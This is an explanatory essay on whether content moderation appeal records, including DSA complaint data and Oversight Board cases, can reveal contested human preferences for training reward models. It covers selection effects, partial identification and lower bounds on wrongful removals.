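# Content moderation appeal records as evidence about contested human preferences

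## What a moderation dispute records and what preference modelling needs

Content moderation means deciding what may stay on an online platform, and disputes over these decisions produce data at every step. A *moderation decision* is a platform's choice to remove, restrict, label or leave up a piece of content, or to suspend an account. The largest platforms make hundreds of millions of these decisions. An *appeal* is a request to review a decision, and can come from the person who posted the content or from someone who reported it. A *reversal* is a review outcome that undoes the original decision.

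Appeal records could be useful to developers of AI systems, who train language models partly on human judgments about which outputs are better or more acceptable. Many of those judgments come from paid workers who, unlike people who appeal, have no stake in the answer. If appeals showed where people really disagree about acceptable content, a model might learn something from them that paid labels miss. Developers would first need to find *contested items*, meaning content on which informed people would still disagree after seeing the same facts and the same rule. Many appeals are about other problems, such as a moderator misreading a caption.

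### One post, from detection to outside review

Suppose Inês, who lives in Lisbon, posts a cartoon on a large social network. The cartoon shows a mayor cutting the ribbon on a seaside town's new sign, which reads "Migrants are vermin. Kitchen staff wanted." Inês means to mock the mayor. The network's rules forbid comparing migrants to animals, with an exception for users who repeat hateful language to condemn it.

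A classifier, a program that scores posts for likely violations, flags the word "vermin", and the network removes the cartoon before any person has looked at it. *Trading nuance for scale* (2025), a study of 439 million decision notices from eight very large platforms in Europe, found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. When the network removes the cartoon, it has a score, a time and the name of a rule, but no human opinion of the cartoon unless a user's report triggered the process.

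Even when moderators review a post, the log can omit most of what happened. In December 2020 a Facebook user posted a meme in which a sweating figure with a Turkish flag for a face hesitates between two buttons, one calling the Armenian genocide a lie and the other saying that the Armenians deserved it. The case later reached the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook. According to the board's *"Two buttons" meme* decision, two moderators reviewed the post within a short time. One found hate speech and the other found a breach of a separate rule on cruel and insensitive content, but Facebook logged only the second finding.

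Inês now receives a *statement of reasons*, the notice that explains a moderation decision to the user, because the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it. This EU law also gives users a right to complain to the platform and to go to an outside dispute body, and it makes platforms publish moderation data. Article 17 requires the notice to cover the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automated tools, the law or contract term at issue, and the ways to contest the decision (Council of the European Union, 2022).

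The network must also file the notice, stripped of personal data, in a public database. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the fields: the ground for the decision, the category of violation, the source of any report, whether software detected the post or decided the case, and up to 5,000 characters on the facts. It lists no field for an appeal or a reversal. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the database does not contain the moderated content. A researcher can therefore learn that a network removed an image on a certain day for illegal or harmful speech, but cannot see the image or find out whether Inês complained and won.

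Inês complains. Article 20 gives her at least six months to do so, free of charge, and the network may not decide her complaint by automated means alone. The form limits what she can say. *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes some forms that take a single click and others with a free-text box. If the form has a text box, Inês can write that the mayor is the target of the joke. That sentence is probably the most valuable thing in the file for anyone studying disagreement, because without it the file shows only that she objected.

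It is hard to establish how often users can add an explanation to an appeal, even for Meta. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025) reports that people could add context to appeals on Facebook from August 2023 and on Instagram from November 2023, a change that followed the Armenian meme case. It counts more than 7.3 million appeals in February 2024 alone, but that figure does not show how many included an explanation. In October 2025, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced a preliminary finding that Meta does not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. A law firm's summary, Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, adds that the appeal routes on Facebook and Instagram do not appear to accept explanations or supporting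 evidence. Meta and the Commission may be describing different versions of the form.

A reviewer then looks at the cartoon. TSPA explains that some platforms show the reviewer little more than the first moderator saw, which keeps the two stages consistent but tends to repeat the original mistake. Others add the user's explanation, their history and any change of policy. The network records an outcome and sends Inês its reasons. The public gets only totals, because under Article 15 platforms report the number of complaints, their basis, the decisions on them and the number of reversals.

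If the network upholds the removal, Inês can turn to an *out-of-court dispute body*, which a national regulator has certified under Article 21 of the DSA. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision does not bind the network. It must give its decision to the parties and report yearly figures to the regulator, but Article 21 does not oblige it to publish its reasoning. If she had posted the cartoon on Facebook or Instagram, she could also have tried the Oversight Board, which takes very few cases, binds Meta on the post in question and publishes its reasons at length. The Board leaves a far more detailed public record than any earlier stage. Its file on the Armenian meme contains the user's statement, Facebook's defence, an account of 23 public comments and the views of a dissenting minority.

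If the network instead leaves the cartoon up, Daniel, a migrant who works in a hotel kitchen and reported it as illegal, can also appeal under Article 20. Because the network has restricted nothing, it owes nobody a statement of reasons, and the public database gains no entry. It tells Daniel its decision but does not publish the exchange. If his appeal succeeds, the cartoon comes down. This happened in the Oversight Board's *Media conspiracy cartoon* (2024), where a user had reported an image insinuating that Jewish people control the media and likening "BLM" to a monkey. Meta first left it up, then removed it once the Board raised the case. An analyst who counted every reversal as support for more permissive speech would put this case on the wrong side.

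### What a reversal can mean

Suppose that the network restores Inês's cartoon. The file now contains the word "reversed", and at least six different stories could lie behind it.

The dullest is a slip. The exception for condemning hatred plainly covered the cartoon, and the classifier or the moderator got it wrong. The Oversight Board describes an Instagram post with a made-up thread in which Elon Musk answers a string of hateful claims with "Looking into this". Meta removed the post, then restored it when the Board asked. The cartoon about media control was the same kind of mistake in the opposite direction. Meta did not go on defending its first decision in either case. (Conceding is cheaper than arguing, so a company's admitted errors may include a few real disputes.)

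The reviewer may also have seen something that the first moderator did not. In the Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, a user spread a political poem over several images in one Instagram post, and Meta's moderators assessed only the image that contained slurs. When two people have assessed different material, their different decisions don't show that they disagree.

The rule may also have changed between the removal and the appeal. Platforms can judge an appeal under the new guidelines, TSPA notes, which saves them from training reviewers in the old ones, and a policy change can sharply increase appeal figures. Long disputes are especially likely to span a policy change. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes company's 'hastily announced' hate speech policy changes* reports on two videos about trans women that the Board took up in August 2024 and decided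 only after Meta had revised its hateful conduct policy in January 2025. The Board agreed with leaving them up. If a decision is reversed after a policy change, the first moderator and the reviewer may both have correctly applied the rules they were given.

The network may also restore the cartoon out of goodwill, because Inês has a large following or a newspaper has called, without anyone deciding that it was acceptable. TSPA's guide describes account managers who guide larger customers through an appeal or escalate it, and companies that recheck decisions once the press notices. It does not claim that such customers receive favours. But where these channels exist, an outcome can depend on who complained as well as on what they posted.

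When a rule is vague, reviewers can apply it to the same cartoon and still disagree. Facebook's policy let users repeat hate speech to condemn it if they made their intent clear. Facebook argued that a viewer could reasonably read the sweating figure as either condemning or embracing the two statements. The majority of the Oversight Board replied that people use this meme to expose contradictions, so the user was clearly mocking the Turkish government. The minority thought the user's intent was not clear enough.

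Meta's own staff disagreed about another cartoon, which concerned the expulsion of ethnic Serbs from the Croatian town of Knin. According to CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, Croatian-speaking reviewers left it up, but Meta's policy team later concluded that it broke the spirit of the hate speech policy, though not the letter. The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon decision* overturned the original choice to leave it up.

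Finally, Inês may accept that the sign breaks the rule but think the rule is bad. Meta's *Comment related to Armenian people and the Armenian genocide* (2023) states that the company bars hate speech, even in satire, because such speech intimidates and excludes people. The user in that case found Facebook's policies too restrictive and told the Board that what offends one person may amuse another. The user and Meta disagreed about what a platform should carry.

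Internal appeals can hardly ever produce a reversal on that last ground. Article 20 requires a platform to restore content when the complaint shows that it is lawful and compatible with the platform's terms. A reviewer can do very little with a complaint that the terms themselves are wrong, so such complaints presumably accumulate among the rejected appeals. The Oversight Board has more room to act on them because it also tests decisions against Meta's stated values and human rights standards. A search for contested preferences that covers only reversals will probably miss many of them.

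Disputes over a vague rule and disputes over the rule itself bear directly on contested preferences, because they can persist even when everyone has the same facts and the same text. Other disputes do not meet that test. A second review corrects a slip, and fuller evidence usually resolves a disagreement between people who had seen different things. After a policy change, the two decisions apply different rules, and a goodwill restoration involves no judgment of the post. Even disputes over a vague rule need careful reading. Both sides of the Board may well have agreed that people should be free to mock genocide denial, and disagreed only about how clearly a user must signal the mockery.

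### From comparisons to a single score

Developers train a *preference model* on human judgments to predict which output people would prefer or accept. When they use its score to train another AI system, they call it a *reward model* and the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that developers use preferences where no answer is correct, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. Judging answers is also much easier than writing them, so the developer shows a rater two answers to the same prompt and records which one the rater prefers.

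To turn wins into numbers, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer to a prompt $x$ gets a score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A scores 1 point higher, its chance is about 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

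Say that 100 raters compare two jokes about Inês's mayor. Joke A keeps the brutal wording of the sign and joke B softens it. Sixty raters choose A. If $p$ is the model's probability for A, training maximises $60 \ln p + 40 \ln(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 0.6$. Solving the formula for the gap gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

Two different crowds could have produced that number. In the first, everyone who reads both jokes prefers A, but 80 of the 100 raters click at random without reading them. A gets all 20 votes from the readers and about 40 from the random clickers, for a total of about 60. In the second crowd, everyone reads carefully, and 60 people firmly prefer A while 40 just as firmly prefer B. The gap is 0.41 in both cases, but a system that tells joke A would suit everyone in the first crowd who reads it and disappoint 40 people in the second.

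Asking the same people twice would help tell the two crowds apart. Adding more raters would not, since ten thousand from either crowd would only make the 0.41 more precise. In the careless crowd, the 20 readers repeat their answer and half of the 80 clickers repeat theirs by chance, so about 60% give the same answer both times. In the divided crowd, everybody does. But the developer has to know which answers came from the same person, and a tally of wins does not preserve that. Lambert lists whether disagreement is noise or signal among the open questions about preference data, and some training methods try to preserve a split instead of averaging it away.

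The single score is also weak because, as Lambert points out, it has to combine the effects of honesty, tone, length, the rater's culture and even the design of the screen. For example, the same number would reflect both a joke's wit and its cruelty.

Inês's file holds a classifier's score, one objection and one or two official verdicts, not a hundred comparisons. It would be strange to count those verdicts as votes for "leave up" or "remove", because the reviewer had the power to overrule the moderator and may have had more context or a newer rule. If the moderator chose removal and the reviewer chose restoration, counting votes would give a gap of $\ln(0.5/0.5)$, or zero, which would imply that opinion on the cartoon was evenly divided. A post also gets a second verdict only if somebody contests the first, which raises a separate problem of inference. To separate carelessness from conviction,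 the file would need several people's judgments of the same post under the same rule, and a way to follow each person across cases.

### Whose judgment it is, and why it counts

If the 60–40 split is real, what a developer should do about it depends on why the raters' answers count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, the people who label training data.

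In the *extension* role, annotators answer as the system's designers would, and the designers can overrule answers they think are wrong. Coyne places OpenAI's InstructGPT project here, since its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and tended to turn away labellers who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In the *evidence* role, annotators tell the designers something they do not already know, such as whether a dosage is correct or what a community thinks. In the *authority* role, the annotators' choice gives the designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are. Coyne compares these annotators to a "mini-legislature" and says that they must be a random or representative selection of the population, and that the designers probably need to have consented to defer to them.

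The same split calls for different treatment in each role. For a developer who wants to extend the team's own view, the 40 dissenters are mostly noise. If the question is factual, the majority answer is a defensible guess. If the question is what a community thinks, the 60–40 split is the answer, and recording only "A" discards that finding. If the respondents serve as an authority, majority rule is a natural starting point, but Coyne holds that only a further moral argument can show whether it is fair.

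Coyne recommends judging offensiveness by evidence about community preferences, because a community's own standards determine what is offensive. For politically controversial questions, Coyne recommends relying on authority. Inês's cartoon raises both issues, because people can ask whether it is offensive and whether a platform or model should refuse to produce it.

An appellant such as Inês cannot fill the extension role, because she appealed out of disagreement with the platform's judgment. She can still supply evidence, since she knows what she meant and how the joke sounds in Lisbon. Daniel can too, since he knows better than most reviewers what it is like to read that sign. Coyne makes a related point using standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know: often only those in the right position can foresee how a decision will harm them. On the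 wider community's preferences, though, Inês and Daniel each offer only one person's view, and neither was chosen by sampling. Neither has authority in Coyne's sense, because they have a right to have the decision reviewed but no right to make it.

An internal reviewer fits the extension role almost perfectly. One of Coyne's sample questions for that role, "Which best fits company policy?", more or less describes the reviewer's job. But the reviewer extends the judgment of the *platform's* policy staff, so another company that trains a model on those verdicts is indirectly training it on the platform's policy. If that company then advertises the model as a reflection of community standards, it commits what Coyne calls misattribution, and some of the responsibility for the model's behaviour seems to shift to a public that never had a say. The reviewer's role is less clear when the rules are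 vague. Coyne suggests that answering hard, open-ended cases is closer to exercising authority than to supplying evidence. A reviewer who decides whether Inês made her intent clear *enough* seems to be exercising that authority without having been anyone's representative.

Outside reviewers differ in their authority. Dispute bodies under the DSA are certified for their expertise and impartiality, but their decisions are not binding, so they mainly offer evidence. The Oversight Board has authority over Meta, which agreed to it, but no other AI developer has agreed to follow the Board. According to TSPA, its members include prominent academics, senior figures from non-profit organisations and former members of government, so they are not a representative sample of the public.

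Ratings by volunteers come closest to what a preference model needs. In Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter), volunteers write notes on posts and rate one another's notes, and X publishes the ratings. Many people judge the same note, whereas an appeal almost never has many people judging the same item. The ratings could serve as evidence about preferences if an analyst can account for who volunteers. The volunteers also meet half of Coyne's test for authority, because X has agreed to let the scored ratings decide which notes it shows, but they selected themselves and represent nobody else. They also rate whether a note is helpful, which is a different question from whether the post should stay up.

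## What can be inferred from disputes that people choose to bring

Inês appealed the removal of her cartoon. Another user whose similar cartoon was removed might not have appealed, and then no second reviewer would have judged it. The *reversal rate* is the number of reversals divided by the number of decided appeals, so it depends both on how many removals a second reviewer would reverse and on how often users ask for a second review.

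Suppose a network has two groups of users, sellers who run shops and hobbyists who chat. The network removes 100,000 posts from each group, and in each group a second reviewer would reverse 10,000 of the removals if they came up for review. Sellers appeal 30% of those 10,000 and win 3,000 reversals, while hobbyists appeal 5% and win 500. An analyst who counted reversals would conclude that the network makes six times as many mistakes with sellers as with hobbyists, although it makes the same number with both.

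Dividing by the number of appeals does not fix this. Suppose sellers also appeal 30% of the removals that a reviewer would uphold, while hobbyists appeal only 0.5% of theirs. Sellers then win 10% of their 30,000 appeals and hobbyists win 53% of their 950, so the problem now appears to be worse for hobbyists.

Let $q$ be the share of removals that a reviewer would reverse, $a_r$ the share of those that users appeal, and $a_u$ the share they appeal of the removals that a reviewer would uphold. Then

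$$\frac{\text{reversals}}{\text{upheld appeals}} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{a_r}{a_u}$$

The first factor is 1/9 for both groups, and the second is 1 for sellers and 10 for hobbyists. An appeal log shows only their product, so a rising reversal rate could mean that moderation got worse or that people with hopeless cases stopped appealing.

The same difficulty arises with court cases. In *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, Eisenberg and Farber assume that individuals vary more than corporations in their litigiousness, meaning how burdensome they find it to sue. From that assumption they derive predictions about how often cases go to trial and how often plaintiffs win, and they test these predictions on data from more than 200,000 federal civil suits.

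### Verdicts that exist only on request

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of gap the *selective labels problem*. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, so the recorded outcomes cover only defendants whom judges already considered safe enough to release.

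D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls a consulting job for a company that wanted software to help decide on very small loans. When a loan officer had approved an applicant the software would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right. But when the officer had refused someone the software would have accepted, there was no loan and so no repayment record.

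A removal gets a second reviewer's verdict only if the user appeals. Users also know things that the log leaves out, such as whether a post was meant to mock the mayor. If people with a good explanation appeal more often, an appealed removal and an unappealed one can look identical in the log (same rule, language and classifier score) and still have very different chances of reversal. An analyst therefore can't infer the missing verdicts by matching each unappealed removal to a similar appealed one.

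*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range instead of a single number when the person who controls selection sees more than the recorded data. To get a single number, an analyst has to assume that selection is unrelated to the outcome after accounting for the recorded data, and that every kind of case has a real chance of entering the record.

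Appeal records often lack some kinds of cases entirely. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that outcomes are never observed for people whom experts very easily classify in a way that leaves the outcome unrecorded. Similarly, in moderation, the owner of ten thousand spam accounts is unlikely to appeal each removal, and a user who has left the network may never read the notice. Statistical corrections that give more weight to rare cases cannot account for kinds of cases that never appear.

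Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a way around the problem for bail, called *contraction*, which requires judges who differ in leniency. The analyst starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, since that judge leaves the fewest outcomes hidden. The prediction software being tested then selects the riskiest of them to detain until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge, and the analyst compares how often defendants released by the software and by the stricter judge failed to return to court. This works if defendants are assigned to judges more or less at random. The nearest equivalent among appeals would be a group of users who contest nearly everything, but nobody assigns removals to users at random. A platform would have to create the variation in appeal rates itself, for instance by making appeals easier for a random half of its users.

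### How little the record fixes by itself

Suppose that a platform removes 1,000,000 posts in a year. Users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and reviewers reverse 8,000. The reversal rate is 40%, which would look alarming in a headline. But what share of the whole million would a reviewer reverse? Reviewers have answered for 20,000 posts. Of the other 980,000, they might reverse none or all:

$$\frac{8{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.8\% \;\le\; q \;\le\; \frac{8{,}000 + 980{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 98.8\%$$

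The range is 98 percentage points wide because nobody appealed 98% of the removals. Hiring better reviewers or collecting ten years of the same data would not narrow it.

Economists call the study of such ranges *partial identification*. Manski and Molinari (2020) used it in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. By April 6, 2020, New York had tested only about 1.7% of its population, so with no assumption about everybody else, the possible infection rates covered a range of more than 98 percentage points. Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to have had the virus than tested people, which was hard to dispute because testing generally required symptoms or close contact with an infected person. After also allowing for false negatives, they put New York's infection rate between 0.8% and 64.5%.

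The equivalent assumption for appeals is that an unappealed removal is no more likely to be reversible than an appealed one. This would lower the top of the platform's range from 98.8% to 40%. The assumption is somewhat plausible because users with a good case have more reason to appeal. But someone screened who got tested, and there is usually no such screening for appeals. If sellers routinely contest every removal while people whose jokes were misclassified give up, the unappealed removals could easily be more likely to be reversible.

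Stronger assumptions produce narrower ranges. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) shows that the upper bound on infections falls as the analyst sets tighter limits on how selective testing can be. Similarly, in the formula for sellers and hobbyists, if reversible removals are between two and ten times as likely as other removals to be appealed, the 40% reversal rate implies that a reviewer would reverse between 6.25% and 25% of all removals.

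The figures "two" and "ten" are made up. To measure the ratio, the platform would have to review a random sample of removals that nobody appealed, and with that sample it would hardly need the appeals. Manski and Molinari call it misguided to report a single estimate that rests on poorly justified assumptions, and that criticism would apply to most attempts to estimate a general error rate from an appeal log.

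### Do people bring the close cases?

Legal scholars have a more specific theory about which disputes people pursue. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) argues that the lawsuits that go to trial instead of settling are the close ones. If the same were true of moderation appeals, they would be a convenient place to look for contested content.

Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), lay out the model. Every dispute is a point on a line that measures how far the defendant's conduct fell short of what the law requires. The plaintiff wins if the point lies beyond the legal standard and loses if it doesn't. Both sides know where the standard is, but each sees the position of the case with some error. From that blurred view the plaintiff estimates her chance of winning at $P_p$, and the defendant estimates *her* chance of winning at $P_d$.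 If $J$ is the sum at stake, $C$ the two sides' combined cost of a trial and $S$ their combined cost of settling, they go to trial when

$$P_p - P_d > \frac{C - S}{J}$$

In words, the plaintiff is so much more optimistic than the defendant that no payment would satisfy both.

Suppose €100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the parties €20,000 more in total than settling. They will go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning exceeds the defendant's by more than 20 percentage points. The defendant places the case one standard deviation further in his own favour than the plaintiff does. If she places it exactly at the legal standard, she gives herself a 50% chance and he gives her 16%, so they go to trial. If she places it two standard deviations short of the standard, she gives herself about 2% and he gives her 0.1%, so they settle. The same difference in perception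 creates a much larger gap between their estimates when the case is near the standard.

Trials therefore cluster around the legal standard, with about as many cases just above it as just below, so plaintiffs win about half of them. As the parties' errors shrink towards zero, the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50%, wherever the standard is set.

If appeals worked this way, an appeal log would be a ready-made collection of borderline posts. But the reversal rate would not show how strict the platform was, because it would be near 50% under either a strict rule or a lax one.

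Later research has supported the general idea of selection much better than the specific prediction of a 50% win rate. Lee and Klerman (2016) proved in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* that the 50% limit follows from the model's assumptions, but Klerman and Lee report that most other models of litigation do not predict it. One by Steven Shavell, in which one side knows more than the other, allows any win rate.

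The 50% figure is also hard to test because it applies in the limit where the share of disputes going to trial approaches zero. Priest and Klein thought American courts were close to that limit because only 1% of cases went to trial. But many of the other cases ended with a judge's ruling, and a better estimate of the settlement rate is about two-thirds. Joel Waldfogel found that win rates were very close to 50% where trials were rare and deviated widely where they were common, which is some of the best support for the theory. In *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999) fitted the model to trial rates and win rates together, and it matched the data for four of six types of case.

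Direct evidence from two settings shows large selection effects in opposite directions, which is odder than the theory would suggest. Klerman and Lee describe a study in which experts read the files of settled and tried medical malpractice claims. Claims that involved a real medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for those that did not, so trials over-represented weak claims. Klerman's study of private criminal prosecutions in the thirteenth century used a period when judges took jury verdicts even in cases that the parties had settled. Defendants were guilty in 82% of the litigated cases and 37% of the settled ones, so litigation over-represented strong claims.

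The conditions behind the 50% prediction are mostly absent on platforms. A platform does not bargain with Inês over how much of her cartoon to restore, so settlements don't remove the easy cases. Appeals are free for users in the EU, so a hopeless appeal takes her only the time needed to fill in the form. The user alone decides whether to appeal, and presumably does so when the chance of success multiplied by the value of the post is greater than the value of the effort saved by not appealing. A shop whose page brings in €5,000 a month should appeal even with a 1% chance of success, which is worth €50, while a teenager who lost a comment worth ten cents to her may not appeal even with a 90% chance.

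Priest and Klein's prediction also requires the two sides to have equal stakes, but the shop has far more to lose than the platform. In their model, a plaintiff with more at stake than the defendant wins more than half of her trials, because she holds out for more than the defendant would pay even when both expect her to win. Without settlement, higher stakes should instead lower the success rate, because they make weak cases worth bringing. Even if a platform reported a reversal rate of 50%, that would not be evidence that its users were contesting borderline posts.

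### A lower bound that holds whoever appeals

Because people choose whether to appeal, reversals can't reliably estimate how much a platform gets wrong. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a purely theoretical paper by three Meta employees, shows that reversals still set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, however unrepresentative the people who appeal may be.

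Let $D$ be the removals in some well-defined batch, $R$ the reversals of those removals after appeals, and $F$ the unknown number of removals that were wrong. The argument needs four assumptions:

- Every counted reversal belongs to a removal in the batch. A platform can't simply divide March's reversals by March's removals, because some of the reversals concern posts that it removed in February.
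- No removal counts twice.
- The second reviewer saw the same evidence and context as the original decision-maker, and applied the same version of the policy just as strictly.
- The second reviewer was competent, so a reversal really does identify a removal that did not fit the policy.

Under these assumptions, the reversed removals are a subset of the wrongful ones, so $R \le F$ regardless of who appeals. Agarwal and colleagues note that selection makes a bound loose but cannot reverse it. In the earlier example, the true figure is 10,000 for each group, and the bound is 3,000 for sellers and 500 for hobbyists, so it holds for both but is much looser for hobbyists.

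Some reversals will fail the conditions, for example because the policy had changed or the platform restored a post out of goodwill. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of reversals that fail, the bound becomes $F \ge (1-\varepsilon)R$.

Agarwal and colleagues then test the bound against a promise. Suppose that a platform declares in advance that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong. It removes 1,000,000 posts and later reverses 47,000 of the removals, or 4.7%. The promise allowed 30,000 errors, so the platform has broken it unless enough of the reversals were not genuine. The break-even share is

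$$\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{0.03 \times 1{,}000{,}000}{47{,}000} \approx 36.2\%$$

The finding holds as long as fewer than 36.2% of the reversals fail the conditions. If every reversal is genuine, an analyst can detect the breach without waiting for the last appeal, as soon as the count of reversals passes 30,000, about 64% of the final total.

Agarwal and colleagues may be too optimistic in thinking that the break-even value will usually leave enough room for a platform to act without measuring $\varepsilon$. Under their assumptions, an appeal that includes new evidence is a new decision, and Inês's explanation that the mayor is the target of the joke is arguably new evidence. On a platform that invites users to explain themselves, a large share of the successful appeals might therefore not count. Nobody can tell whether that share is nearer 5% or 50% without rechecking a sample of granted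 appeals against the original file.

The method can show that a platform exceeded its promised error rate, but not that it stayed within it. A platform can lower $R$ by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any mistakes. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, a platform that promised a 3% error rate will always pass the test, however poor its moderation. When a count does exceed the promised rate, Agarwal and colleagues first suspect a record-keeping error, such as a log that mixes user appeals with bulk restorations. The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of accuracy but not to declare a target beforehand, so outsiders have little to test. If a platform defines accuracy as the share of decisions not overturned, testing that figure against its appeal record would only compare the record with itself.

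The same reasoning applies to Daniel, who wanted the cartoon taken down. Suppose the platform initially left up 140,000 posts, then removed them after users reported them, with no change in the evidence or the policy. Even if all of its 1,000,000 other removals were right, it had initially caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violating posts, or 87.7%. This upper limit is less reliable than the bound from appeals because it holds only if the million includes every other removal of violating content in that area, and large platforms remove posts through several separate systems.

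### Why an audit does not turn the bound into a quality test

Many platforms have experts recheck a random sample of removals. Agarwal and colleagues first built a check that raises an alarm when reversals exceed the highest error count that this audit allows, and they found that the check does not work.

Suppose the auditors estimate that 5% of removals are wrong, with an upper confidence limit of 6%. On a million removals, the alarm goes off at more than 60,000 reversals. If the error rate then doubles to 10%, competent auditors will detect the change, and their upper limit will rise to perhaps 11%, which moves the threshold to 110,000. Genuine reversals cannot exceed the 100,000 wrong removals, so the alarm does not go off despite the higher error rate.

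In general, let $L$ be a lower bound that never exceeds the true number of errors $Q$, and let $U$ be an upper confidence limit that falls below $Q$ with probability at most $\alpha$. If $L > U$, then $Q > U$ as well, because $Q$ is at least as large as $L$. So

$$P(L > U) \le P(Q > U) \le \alpha$$

With a typical $\alpha$ of 2.5%, the alarm sounds at most 2.5% of the time, however bad moderation is. When it does sound, the cause is probably a fault in the audit or the reversal count, so the alarm doesn't show that moderation is poor. A target fixed in advance avoids this problem because it doesn't change when errors increase. Comparing reversals with the audit's central estimate would also keep some power to detect bad moderation, but it would give a false alarm about half the time in borderline cases.

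### From wrongful removals to human disagreement

In this argument, "wrong" means wrong by the platform's own policy, as its reviewers apply it. If the policy bans a joke that nearly everyone would accept, removing the joke counts as correct. If the classifier, the reviewers and the auditors all misread the policy the same way, their mistake produces no reversals.

The reversals that best fit the assumptions of Agarwal and colleagues are corrections of clear mistakes, which do little to identify contested content. A reviewer who restores doubtful posts to give users the benefit of the doubt violates the assumption of equal strictness. The bound excludes these reversals, though the posts involved may well be the ones that divide people.

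The reasoning behind the bound on wrongful removals also gives a lower bound on contested removals, provided that somebody checks the appealed cases directly for disagreement. Suppose the platform with 8,000 reversals and 12,000 upheld appeals gives a panel of informed people a random sample of both, with the same facts and the same rule, and the panel remains divided over 5% of the reversals and 15% of the upheld appeals. Then about 400 reversals and 1,800 upheld appeals are contested, so at least about 2,200 of the million removals are contested, regardless of who chose to appeal. Most of these are upheld appeals, which add nothing to the bound on wrongful removals.

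A developer could use those 2,200 posts as examples of disagreement, but not to estimate how common disagreement is. They make up 0.22% of removals, and the true share could be far higher. The developer also couldn't use them to identify the most divided topics or communities, because each group's count is only a minimum. As with the sellers and hobbyists, the group with the higher minimum may not have more disagreement.

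Platforms can also use the decisions of individual reviewers, which are easier to collect. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, examined what can be inferred about judges from such decisions when each case is randomly assigned to a single judge. Two judges who each find for the plaintiff half the time might agree on every case or on none. Fischman checked this with two US Supreme Court justices, who vote on the same cases. Over ten terms, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Based on those rates alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases, and they actually disagreed in 41%.

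Fischman distinguishes disagreement between judges from two possible explanations for it. One is *error*, where the law requires a particular result and the judge reaches another. The other is *indeterminacy*, where the law does not require a unique result. Indeterminacy is much closer to a contested item. Judges' decisions cannot be used to measure the rates of error and indeterminacy separately, but each rate limits the other.

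Suppose three reviewers handle equal, random shares of the appeals and restore 20%, 35% and 50% of the posts. If they never make mistakes, the rule must allow either decision in at least 30% of cases, the gap between the strictest and most lenient reviewers. If the rule allows only one decision in every case, the reviewers must be wrong in at least 10% of cases on average, because their restoration rates are 15, 0 and 15 percentage points from the middle rate. The appeal log doesn't show how much of the variation comes from error and how much from the rule leaving cases open, but it does show that the rule can't both settle every case and be applied correctly every time.

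A further stage of review can tighten such limits. *Judicial Errors*, a study of Canadian refugee appeals, used decisions made in several stages to show that decision-makers disagree in at least 17% of all appeals. That minimum is two and a half times the estimate from existing methods and is large for a system that approves only 14% of appeals on average.

Even a precise figure for disagreement among reviewers would describe only the appeals that reached them. Fischman notes that judges might rank all potential disputes from weak to strong in much the same order and still disagree as often as their decision rates allow on the cases that come to court, because the clear cases have settled. Similarly, if a platform restores obvious mistakes automatically and sends only difficult appeals to human reviewers, those reviewers could seem deeply divided even if they agreed about almost everything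 that users post.

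## What official complaint statistics show

The DSA requires platforms to count the appeals they receive. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in two years, and the platforms reversed almost 50 million of them (30%).

Most of these appeals were presumably about whether a company had applied its own rules correctly. The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms and conditions, and the rest to remove content reported as illegal.

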